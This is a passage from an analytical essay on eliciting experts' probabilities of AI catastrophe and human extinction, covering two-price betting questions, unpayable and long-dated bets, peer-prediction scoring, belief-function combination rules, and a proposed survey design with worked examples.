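Asking for both a buying and a selling price would help most when people don't hold their numbers firmly. For example, someone who answers 5% might buy a ticket at 0.001 and sell it at 0.20. Some researchers already give limits when they can speak freely. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes a series of video interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction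 at no less than 10%. This sets only a lower limit, but a form that accepts a single number would probably record it as 10%.

Asking for two prices could also reveal rounding. If a researcher answers 5% but would still buy a ticket at 0.06, her answer was too low. She may also round her prices, for example to 0.05 and 0.10, but the analyst at least knows that she didn't mean exactly 5%.

Anchoring is harder to detect, because the response scale may move both prices together. Someone who would have said 5% on a percentage scale might buy at 0.04 and sell at 0.06, then give two prices in the millionths after reading about lightning. Each spread would look narrow, so an interviewer would notice the problem only by asking in both formats. Two prices also don't help when someone misreads the question. A LEAP panelist who thought she was forecasting AI progress could have given consistent prices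 for the wrong event.

Vaguely defined events cause similar trouble. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how people divide their probability between literal extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Two researchers could name the same prices while imagining different catastrophes. A wide spread might mean that a researcher doesn't know how likely the event is, or that she doesn't know what would count as the event.

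Even when a question includes numerical thresholds, experts may interpret it differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, 272 experts judged 24 risks under two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic safety measures. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack could cause such losses without killing anyone, so one expert may be thinking of mass death while another is thinking of a costly computer failure.

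A second price also can't correct for who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, attendees gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The paper's explanations include the self-selected audience, but the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" and replaced the free numerical answer with bins, and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey. Asking each person for two prices wouldn't have separated these causes.

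AI Impacts doesn't mention risk in its survey invitations, and in 2023 about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. A small group of worried researchers is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though people who reply may still differ in other ways from people who don't.

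The bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to invite.

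## Bets that could not be paid

AI Impacts asks researchers about human extinction, but nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. An expert would pay nothing for a ticket promising €100 if AI causes extinction, whether she thinks the chance is 1% or 60%. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking someone how likely her firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promising to pay her when the quarter ends. She gets the money only if the firm survives. Under the quadratic rule, if she believes the probability of bankruptcy is p and reports q, her expected payment is (1 − p)(1 − q²), so her best report is q = 0 whatever she believes.

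Asking for two prices doesn't expose the problem. If the expert pays for her tickets only when they are due to be settled, she would offer nothing for the ticket on extinction and up to 1 for the ticket on survival. These buying prices add up to 1, so an analyst would record her as completely sure that humanity will survive.

Bets can still work for questions that are unlikely to be checked. Lehmann notes that experts asked whether ten studies would replicate should still answer honestly if there is only some chance that anyone will repeat one of them. This works as long as the chance of a check doesn't depend on the answer. Bets on extinction don't meet this condition, because whether anyone can check the answer depends entirely on whether extinction happens.

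### Distant dates and missing tests

Distant settlement dates distort prices in a different way. Someone who discounts future money by 3% a year values €100 in 2100 at about €11 today. If she gives an event a 5% chance of happening by then, she will pay 56 cents for a €100 ticket on it, which looks like a probability of 0.6%. She would also sell the ticket for 56 cents, because she could keep the money for 74 years before having to pay out, so her spread appears to be zero. But she would pay only €10.66 for a ticket on the opposite event. Her two buying prices total 0.11 per euro of payout, which implies a spread of 0.89. Asking for buying and selling prices on one ticket is therefore equivalent to asking for buying prices on an event and its opposite only when bets settle quickly.

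Long Bets, a service connected with the Long Now Foundation, invests the stakes and pays the winner's chosen charity. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, half of the fund's growth goes to the foundation and every bet is at even odds. Accepting a bet at even odds shows whether a person's probability is above or below 50%, which is little help when most researchers put the event at 5% or 10%.

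Two people who can't agree on a test to settle a bet can instead choose a judge. The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, about whether AI will transform the world economy. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan himself finds it plausible that one of several conditions held in any year up to 2044. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, so a bet on that question would depend on Bostrom's opinion.

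Doubt about whether a judge will ever rule also affects prices. *Imprecise Probability I*, a blog post, advises selling tickets on a question that you expect never to resolve. Suppose an expert gives an event exactly a 20% chance, thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will settle the question, and knows that unsettled tickets pay nothing. She will pay 0.14 for the ticket on the event and 0.56 for the one against it. The implied spread of 0.30 reflects the question's poor wording rather than any doubt about the probability.

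### Paying first

A bet on extinction can benefit both sides if the person who expects survival pays in advance. In January 2017, Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI not under human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

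Let p be Yudkowsky's probability that he won't have to repay, and r his real discount rate, the yearly rate at which he marks down money he is sure he will be around to pay. The bet is worth

100 − (1 − p) × 200/(1 + r)^13

to him. Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

Yudkowsky gains if his probability is higher than this, and Caplan gains if his is lower, assuming he has the same discount rate. In 2026 Caplan made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). That bet runs for just under four years, so the exponent is about 4 instead of 13.

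| Real discount rate | Break-even probability over 13 years | Over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | below zero | 27% |

Over 13 years, the break-even probability reaches zero at a discount rate of about 5.5%. Anyone with a higher discount rate should take Yudkowsky's side even if she is certain that the world will survive. Caplan called the bet primarily one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The second bet lasts four years, which raises the threshold to 19%, so it is better evidence of what Colbourn believes.

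In a comment on the 2017 post, Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. For someone with good credit, it hardly differs. A pessimist who can borrow at 3% above inflation should borrow from a bank instead of taking Caplan's bet, however sure she is that the world will end, because in that case she won't repay the bank either. Two people who agree about the risk may also both want to bet if they discount future money at different rates. If both put the risk at 10%, the one who pays first expects to gain $39 at a discount rate of 2%, and the one who takes the money expects to gain $16 at a rate of 6%. Whether someone takes the bet therefore depends on their patience and access to credit as well as their beliefs.

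An interviewer can't separate an expert's probability of extinction from her discount rate by asking what she would repay on an ordinary loan, because her answer would already allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. The problem is worst for small probabilities. A ticket that pays 1 in four years if humanity survives is worth 0.95 both to someone who puts extinction at 5% and doesn't discount, and to someone who is certain of survival and discounts by 1.3% a year.

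Yudkowsky's motives make his acceptance of the bet weak evidence of what he believed. He said in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he wanted to exploit the pattern by having Caplan bet on survival. He added that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view. Other commenters wondered whether both men or their heirs would remember to settle.

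Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but a person who puts the chance at 20% still has, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

### Betting on earlier events

An interviewer can replace the unpayable bet with one on an earlier event that would change the expert's mind. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that an AI system will cause a defined disaster by 2030. She puts extinction by 2100 at 30% if the disaster happens and at 2% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of extinction is

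0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.048.

The interviewer can settle a bet on the expert's 10% probability of disaster, but not on her probabilities of extinction, which are 30% if the disaster happens and 2% if it doesn't. If she would buy the disaster ticket at 0.05 and sell it at 0.20, her overall probability of extinction runs from 3.4% to 7.6%. If she is also unsure of the other two figures and gives ranges of 10–60% and 0.5–5%, the result runs from 1% to 16%, and most of that width comes from the two figures that no bet can check.

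Good indicator events are also hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which 21 AI experts built trees of linked questions, each chosen for how much its answer would change their forecast. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, and found questions from the trees that resolve in 2030 about nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. This is encouraging, but the panel was very small, and "informative" here means how much the superforecasters expected to change their own minds. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series based on that work, asks whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and pairs this with four nearer-term indicators. *CruxBench* (2026) asks language models to find such questions, and its instructions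 describe an ideal question as one whose answer would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together.

Earlier events could also help identify whose long-run forecasts deserve trust, but so far they haven't. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their beliefs about existential risk. Experts had given a higher average probability than superforecasters to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks (24.6% compared with 9.7%), but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Many of those questions were about topics such as hydrogen prices, and skill at forecasting these may have little to do with judging AI.

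### Predicting other forecasters

Other methods pay people according to what other forecasters say. In *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser divides forecasters into separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, reason that if everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to research it too. They admit that forecasters may also all do no research and have no reason to change. If three forecasters win a prize only for identical answers, and each expects the others to answer "zero", none gains by doing the work. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong records and making sure that at least one is known to try hard.

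They tested the incentive on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, one competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters, and one could win only by lottery. The groups' median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, so predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting reality. On a second measure, which covered each person's full range of forecasts, the group predicting the panel did slightly but significantly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy, though still better than the lottery group.

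Lehmann points out that the participants may have treated the superforecasters' answers as a close stand-in for the truth, since the superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes. A panel asked about extinction has no such link to real outcomes. Even careful answers may be about other people's opinions, as the misreported LEAP forecast showed.

The method is least suited to people with private knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a player must label a picture with the same word as a stranger. She recognises an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx". Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make most knowledge less private. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But people outside an AI company may be unable to find the result of its confidential test. If that result raises an employee's probability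 from 5% to 20%, and she expects the other group to say 5%, she is paid to say 5% too.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market that pays forecasters without needing to know the outcome. Forecasters answer in turn and see all earlier answers, and the market has a fixed probability of closing after each answer. Most forecasters earn money for moving the forecast closer to the final one, while the last few get a flat fee. An employee who answers 20% can therefore earn money by influencing later answers, but only if later forecasters take her answer as a sign that she knows something. The proof assumes that everyone started from the same beliefs and differs only in the information they have received since. AI researchers have often seen the same public evidence and still disagree, so this assumption fits them poorly.

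Skill at predicting others might also indicate good judgment, an idea called *intersubjective accuracy*. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends it for topics where outcomes arrive too late to score. The 2022 tournament measured it, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports large differences in forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100:

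| | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The paper suggests that the best predictors of others' estimates plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best. A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so someone whose view is far from the typical one will predict others badly. When typical estimates are a few per cent, nobody can be far below them, so the worst predictors will mostly be people with high estimates. This could happen even if those people were right.

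Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for paying people for their answers without knowing the truth, and can't yet recommend any for use in science, policy or business. Gao and colleagues (2014) had participants play a simple game that paid them for matching others' answers. The participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people paid a flat fee were more honest.

### Comparing without paying

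The simplest substitute is the matching method without a prize. The interviewer asks whether AI causing human extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from a bag of 1,000 balls, and varies the number of red balls. If the expert thinks extinction is more likely than drawing one of 20 red balls, less likely than drawing one of 80, and can't decide for numbers in between, her range is 2–8%. The interviewer should ask which is more likely rather than which she would prefer to bet on, because she couldn't collect a prize if humans were extinct.

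If a bet can't be paid, the expert gains nothing by thinking hard and loses nothing by shading her answer. Lehmann describes an experiment by Barrage and Lee in which 81% of participants said they would vote to donate to a public good, but only 40% did so when the donation was real. Telling participants that a scoring method rewarded honesty reduced the 81% to 66%, but only women and inexperienced participants responded. That promise may also be false, since such methods reward honesty only if everyone else is honest, and AI researchers are likely to notice this. Still, a flattering answer is less tempting when the question is about the number of balls in a bag. For questions about extinction, an unpaid comparison also avoids the distortion caused by the fact that a winner would be dead and unable to collect.

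### Asking the people who build the systems

Bets on nearer events, such as a government halting the training of large models, can still be paid. Employees of AI companies may know the most about these events, but they also have the most at stake in them.

Suppose an extra euro is worth k times as much to an employee if the event happens as if it doesn't. If she believes p and buys a small ticket at price b, she breaks even when p × k × (1 − b) = (1 − p) × b, so the most she will pay is

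b = pk / (pk + 1 − p).

An employee with €1 million, mostly in her employer's shares, would have only €400,000 left after a halt. If the value of an extra euro to her is inversely proportional to her wealth, that euro is worth 2.5 times as much to her after a halt, so k is 2.5. For an event that would double her wealth, k is 0.5.

| Effect of the event on her wealth | Price if she believes 10% | Buying and selling prices if her range is 5–15% |
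|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.15 |
| Falls by 60% | 0.22 | 0.12 and 0.31 |
| Doubles | 0.05 | 0.03 and 0.08 |

She pays more for a ticket on the halt because it works as insurance. Her spread nearly doubles in one case and roughly halves in the other, although she knows the same amount in both. Smaller bets don't help, because the effect comes from her shares, not the ticket. Matching probabilities don't help either, as the engineer's bonus example showed. Extinction is the limiting case, where k = 0 and the price is zero whatever she believes. One remedy is to send her winnings to a charity that would need money equally in both cases.

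An employee may also be able to cause the event she is betting on. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that her company will release a model by June, but she could guarantee it with €100 worth of extra effort. She would pay up to €900 for a ticket that pays €1,000. Her price then reflects the cost of causing the release, not her 20% estimate, and the ticket gives her a reason to rush it. Interviewers should keep payments tiny or exclude such people from bets on their own decisions.

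Nearly all the methods above assume that respondents don't care how anyone uses their answers, a limitation that Lehmann acknowledges. Developers may well care if the results could lead to regulation. Under a quadratic rule with a top payment of €100, a developer who believes the probability is 20% but reports 5% loses €2.25 on average. That won't deter her if strict regulation would cost her thousands, and a colleague who wants strict regulation is tempted to exaggerate. A large survey that publishes only medians weakens both motives, because one answer can hardly move the result.

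Confidentiality limits what the interviewer can publish. An employee who offers 0.90 for a ticket on a release next month has nearly revealed the plan. Publishing only the group's average protects her if the group is large. But if three people from one company take part and their average jumps from 0.30 to 0.60, a competitor can guess why. Questions about the whole industry reveal less, but they also make less use of what she knows.

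Finally, an expert may refuse to profit from a disaster. The interviewer can work around this by offering her only tickets that pay if no disaster happens. If she would pay 0.90 for one, her selling price for a ticket on the disaster is 0.10, but this gives only the upper end of her range. To find the lower end, the interviewer has to ask what she would pay for a ticket on the disaster, or what she would accept to sell a ticket against it. She would profit from either trade if the disaster happened. If she refuses on principle to pay anything for a ticket on the disaster, her lower limit looks like zero.

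## A two-price survey for AI developers and researchers

In a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn proposes something close to asking AI experts for two prices, without mentioning bets. Policymakers would still ask experts how probable a catastrophe is, but would also ask how certain they are that it will occur and how certain they are that it won't. Lohn thinks it would be even better to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

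### Three numbers for one event

Lohn writes the answers as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty in catastrophe, N is certainty in no catastrophe and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, so any two determine the third. For the die with three hidden faces, the triplet for a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. C is the *belief* in catastrophe, and C + I, which equals 1 − N, is its *plausibility*.

A courtroom example shows why C and N needn't add up to 1. Mrs. Peacock, an 80% reliable witness, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to degree 0.80, but the other 0.20 isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness might still name the right man. The triplet is [0.80, 0, 0.20].

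The same ambiguity affects forecasts about AI. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI risk gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Lohn points out that this could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], where the expert has no doubts about the odds, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], where she has almost no evidence either way and considers extinction almost entirely plausible.

The second triplet gives 25% only under the formula in Lohn's footnote, p = C/(C + N). This formula rescales the two buying prices to sum to 1 and leaves out ignorance, as the answer of 1/3 did for the die with hidden faces.

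The main alternative is the midpoint, p = C + I/2, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Cuzzolin (2022), in *The intersection probability*, reviews both formulas among several ways of turning such numbers into one probability. His own proposal gives every outcome the same fraction of the gap between its belief and its plausibility. With only two outcomes, that fraction is one half, so he also arrives at C + I/2. The formulas disagree most when ignorance is large:

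| Triplet | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.003, 0.001, 0.996] | 0.75 | 0.501 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 1 | 0.625 |

In the third and fourth rows, moving 0.002 from one side to the other raises Lohn's probability from 25% to 75%, although the expert knows next to nothing in both cases. In the last row, she is only 25% certain of catastrophe, but the formula gives it a probability of 100% because she has no evidence against it. The footnote also describes ignorance as an even prior, a starting probability of 50%. That description fits C + I/2 better than the formula beside it.

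Philosophers and mathematicians haven't settled which formula is right. Philippe Smets argues in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) that splitting the ignorance equally is the only rational way to get betting odds from beliefs. But an expert who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] may not accept that extinction is about as likely as a coin landing heads. It is safest to ask her for the probability as well, as Lohn recommends, and see which formula comes closer to her answer.

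### Combining two experts

Lohn also works out what to do with several experts. Expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. If neither admits any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying each of A's numbers by each of B's gives four products:

| | B: catastrophe, 0.20 | B: no catastrophe, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
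| A: no catastrophe, 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree in the boxes with 0.03 and 0.68. They contradict each other in the other two boxes, which add up to 0.29. *Dempster's rule* discards the contradictions and divides the rest by 0.71 so that it adds up to 1, which gives the combined triplet [0.042, 0.958, 0]. *Yager's rule* counts the contradictions as ignorance instead, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief in catastrophe is 0.042 under Dempster's rule and 0.03 under Yager's, but its plausibility is 0.042 and 0.32 respectively.

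According to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009), Yager wanted to avoid the counter-intuitive results that Dempster's rule gives when experts strongly disagree. If one expert is 99% certain of catastrophe and another is 99% certain there will be none, Dempster's rule assigns 0.5 to catastrophe, 0.5 to no catastrophe, and 0 to "either", as one would for a fair coin. Yager's rule assigns about 0.01, 0.01, and 0.98.

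Dempster's rule combines experts' answers of 15% and 20% into a probability of about 4%. It treats each answer as a separate piece of evidence and starts from even odds, so both answers count as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had started from a 10% chance and then moved up to 15% and 20% after seeing different evidence, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of 28%. Under Dempster's rule, ten experts who all say [0.20, 0.80, 0] would together give catastrophe a chance of about one in a million. That might make sense if each had done her own research, but AI researchers have mostly read the same papers.

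The choice of rule matters less here than what the analyst assumes about the rest of each expert's answer. If A and B have no evidence against catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80], and both rules give a belief of 0.32. If the analyst goes back to the first pair of triplets but trusts each expert only 30%, the rules give beliefs of 0.078 and 0.076. Trusting the experts less makes catastrophe look more likely because it gives less weight to their evidence against catastrophe. An analyst has to ask the second question to choose between these versions.

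For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*. With two experts, this means multiplying their corresponding numbers, taking square roots and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This method also has a weakness, because if one expert gives zero for the evidence against catastrophe, the pooled figure is zero even if every other expert sees some.

Lohn admits that having several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results is an important shortcoming. Experts who give a belief and a plausibility are still trying to quantify something unknowable, and they have less practice at this than at estimating probabilities. There have been too few AI catastrophes to show which answers are more accurate. He argues mainly that three numbers communicate a risk better than one.

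### From evidence to prices

Lohn defines C and N by evidence rather than bets, so reading them as prices is an interpretation. On this reading, C is the most an expert would pay for a ticket on catastrophe, N is the most she would pay for a ticket on no catastrophe, and I is her spread. The engineer with buying prices of 0.10 and 0.70 for her bridge would have the triplet [0.10, 0.70, 0.20].

Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, support this reading. They define a person's degree of belief in an event as the highest price she would pay for a ticket on it, and they argue that a single price can't distinguish disbelief from a lack of belief. If a man claims to be a child's father and nobody has any evidence, a court that starts from 50% claims more than it knows. Giving no support to either side would be more reasonable.

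But buying prices don't justify Dempster's rule. In *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (2010), Shafer, who developed this theory of belief in the 1970s, distinguishes two ways of connecting beliefs with bets. A person can offer bets at the odds their beliefs imply, or judge that no strategy for exploiting such offers would multiply the money it risks by a large factor. He writes that only the second can justify the rule. Kerkvliet and Meester keep the betting interpretation but reject the rule altogether in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015).

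Experts may also give different answers to the two kinds of question. When asked how strong the evidence is that a fair coin will land heads, one person may say 50% and another may say there isn't any, but both would pay up to 0.50 for the ticket. Asking for prices avoids this ambiguity but brings in the trading habits that widen spreads. A survey could ask some people both kinds of question to see how closely their answers match.

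### What AI surveys have tried so far

Lohn hadn't seen anyone apply belief and plausibility to AI risk when he wrote the brief, though experts on some projects have given ranges. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the four-step question to estimate how much language models would help cybercriminals. Its models often contain tens of quantities, and experts estimate each for five levels of AI capability. One model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. The paper considers Walley's theory as a way to carry ranges through the calculations, but sets it aside partly because the computations can be demanding.

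*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* let experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The points show an expert's uncertainty about how bad the harm will be but give a single probability for each level, as chips in bins do.

Recent experience suggests keeping any new survey short. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) first asked experts about every variable in its risk model, and they found this far too cumbersome. It then asked for one judgement of the whole scenario, which overloaded them in a different way and hid the reasons for their rankings. Only a third version, between the two, drew no complaints about the level of detail. Participants at a workshop on AI risk, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), were interested in testing language models as substitutes because human experts are scarce and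 expensive to consult, but a simulated expert can't show how unsure the real ones are.

### A design for a survey

The following design combines methods that researchers have tried separately but not together. The times and numbers of people are rough estimates for planning that a pilot should replace.

The organisers start with four events and one lottery. If they run the survey in December 2026, the list could be:

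| Ticket | When the answer is known |
|---|---|
| A national government orders a company to stop training an AI model, and the order stays in force for at least 30 days in 2027 | January 2028 |
| One of five named companies withdraws a released AI model for at least 30 days in 2027 and gives safety as the reason | January 2028 |
| AI causes at least 1 million human deaths before 2100 | Too late to pay |
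| AI causes human extinction before 2100 | Never, for the winner |
| A ball drawn from a bag with 200 red balls out of 1,000 is red | Immediately |

Each question needs a named source or judge and only one measure of harm. The scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* combined deaths, money and damage to democracy. It also had a gap, so a loss of $50 billion was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The researchers had found a different problem with the scale by asking six experts to think aloud while using it. The same kind of test could show whether people taking a two-price survey agree on what "AI causes" means.

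The respondent then sets her two prices in chances of a prize instead of money. She imagines holding a bag of 1,000 balls and winning €200 if she draws a red one. She says whether she would swap the bag for a ticket that wins €200 if a government orders a halt. A computer picks each bag from a set of 15, which hold from 1 to 950 red balls, and needs four questions to find her switching point. If she would give up a bag with 20 red balls but not one with 50, the computer records a buying price of 0.02.

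After the questions about the other events, she answers the same question about a ticket that wins if no government orders a halt. If she would give up a bag with at most 900 red balls for this ticket, her selling price for the first ticket is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. Someone who can't decide will probably keep her bag, so her doubts lower both buying prices and widen the spread. Asking about the two tickets at different times makes it harder for her to make the two buying prices add up to 1.

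For the two events that nobody can pay out on, the organisers ask the respondent whether the event or drawing a red ball is more likely, and let her answer "can't say", which counts as keeping the bag. Because the examples people see can change their answers, half of this group should get a list of bags that goes down to one red ball in a million.

The organisers can offer payment for the two events in 2027. They could pay one respondent in 20 and have the computer draw the event, the side and the bag before she starts. With 300 people setting prices, the prizes would cost at most €3,000. The winnings should go to charity, and employees should skip questions about decisions they can influence.

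The computer then checks for answers that guarantee a loss, such as buying prices of 0.15 for a halt and 0.90 against it. It shows the respondent the loss and has her choose which price to change. It also compares prices for related events. Extinction includes a million deaths, so nobody should buy a ticket on extinction at 0.05 while selling one on a million deaths at 0.03.

If a respondent's buying prices add up to less than 1, the computer should leave them alone. The organisers should also keep the original answers, in case respondents correct themselves only to satisfy the program. A little evidence suggests that experts don't accept every number they see. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test that used three altered estimates, with the reasons rewritten to match. Each time, an expert who knew that some values might be false gave comments closer to the original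 estimate than to the altered one. But the test involved only one expert, who was reviewing someone else's figures.

Respondents with a spread then choose the main reason for it. They might know little about the subject, find the evidence thin or contradictory, be unsure what the question means, change their minds from day to day, or dislike betting on it. The forum post *Capturing Uncertainty in Prediction Markets* distinguishes people who don't know because they haven't looked from those who have studied a question and still don't know. The second group's doubt is more informative about the question itself, so the list needs a separate answer for each group. A random half of the respondents also answer Lohn's questions about evidence, and the organisers can compare those answers with the respondents' prices.

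To protect respondents, the organisers should store answers apart from names and payment details. They can ask what kind of employer someone has without asking which one, and publish results only for groups of at least 20. The ticket on five named companies is still riskier for employees than the one on governments.

### One number, a range or two prices

The organisers should assign people at random to one of three formats. For each ticket, the first group gives a single probability, the second gives the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable, and the third sets two prices. When AI Impacts asks for years or probabilities, it keeps each person in the same format throughout to reduce confusion. A two-price survey should do the same.

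| Comparison | What it would measure | Extra time for the longer format |
|---|---|---|
| One number and a range | How many people have no single number in mind, and whether asking for a range shifts the answers | About 4 minutes |
| A range and two prices | Whether bets make people state wider or narrower ranges | About 4 minutes |
| One number and two prices | Whether ordinary survey answers fall between the prices at which people would trade | About 8 minutes |
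| Prices for the event and for the known bag | How much of the spread appears without any doubt about the chances | About 1 minute |

These times assume that the single-number version takes 3 minutes, the range version 7 and the price version 11. The 11 minutes include 40 swap questions at about 8 seconds each, 3 minutes of instructions, and a few minutes for the check and the reasons.

The organisers can compare single numbers with prices even though nobody answers in both formats. A person's single probability should be no lower than her buying price and no higher than her selling price. So if 47% of the single-number group give extinction at least a 10% chance, at most about 47% of the price group should have a buying price of 10% or more, and at least about 47% should have a selling price that high. If only 30% have a selling price of 10% or more, the price format has lowered the answers.

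With 300 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two percentages near 50% is about 8 points, which is small enough to detect a large format effect but not a small one. The organisers would need about 2,450 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. That is nearly as many as AI Impacts had in its whole 2023 survey. At that survey's response rate of about 14%, even 900 respondents would require about 6,500 invitations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had a slightly higher response rate, with 163 completed surveys from 826 tracked invitations.

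Some people will give up on the longer version, and they may not be typical. In the same study, 79% of the experts completed all three rounds, but nobody knows how many would finish 40 swap questions. If people with no firm opinion quit first, the remaining answers will make the group look more certain than it is.

Suppose 60 of the 300 people in the price group quit, and 96 of the remaining 240 (40%) have a spread above 0.20. The share for the full group is then between 32%, if none of the 60 would have had such a wide spread, and 52%, if all of them would have. The organisers should publish both limits along with the dropout rate for each format. If the range is too wide to be useful, they can cut the number of events. Two events and the known bag would need only 24 swap questions.

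### Ada, Ben and Cleo

Three imaginary respondents show what an analyst could learn from the prices. They have set the following prices for a ticket on a government halt:

| | Buying price | Selling price | Midpoint | C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Ben | 15% | 40% | 27.5% | 20% |
| Cleo | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 2% |

Cleo's range contains both Ada's and Ben's, so she doesn't contradict either of them. But if the survey recorded only midpoints, she would seem to agree with Ben and disagree with Ada. Under Lohn's formula, she would seem to do the reverse.

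Ada and Ben disagree enough to trade. Ada will sell a ticket at 10% or more, and Ben will buy one at 15% or less, so they can trade at any price in between. At 12%, Ada expects to gain at least 2 cents per euro of payout, and Ben at least 3 cents, whichever probabilities in their ranges they use. At most one of those ranges can contain the right probability. Cleo won't trade with either of them. She will pay at most 1% for a ticket, but Ada won't sell for less than 10% or Ben for less than 40%. She wants at least 50% to sell one, but Ben will pay at most 15% and Ada at most 2%.

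A prediction market would show the trade at 12% and nothing about Cleo. *Capturing Uncertainty in Prediction Markets* gives an example in which 100 people have researched whether China will invade Taiwan, but 20 are too unsure to bet and another 20 bet very little. The price then mostly reflects the views of the 60 who are confident. The post proposes letting people bet on how many others will choose "uncertain", though one commenter doubts that anyone could reward this without people gaming it. A survey can record Cleo's two prices without finding her a trading partner.

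Many readers will still want one range for the whole group. Here are the results of several ways to get one:

| Method | Combined range |
|---|---|
| Average the buying prices and the selling prices | 6–33% |
| Take the envelope, from the lowest buying price to the highest selling price | 1–50% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 3–27% |
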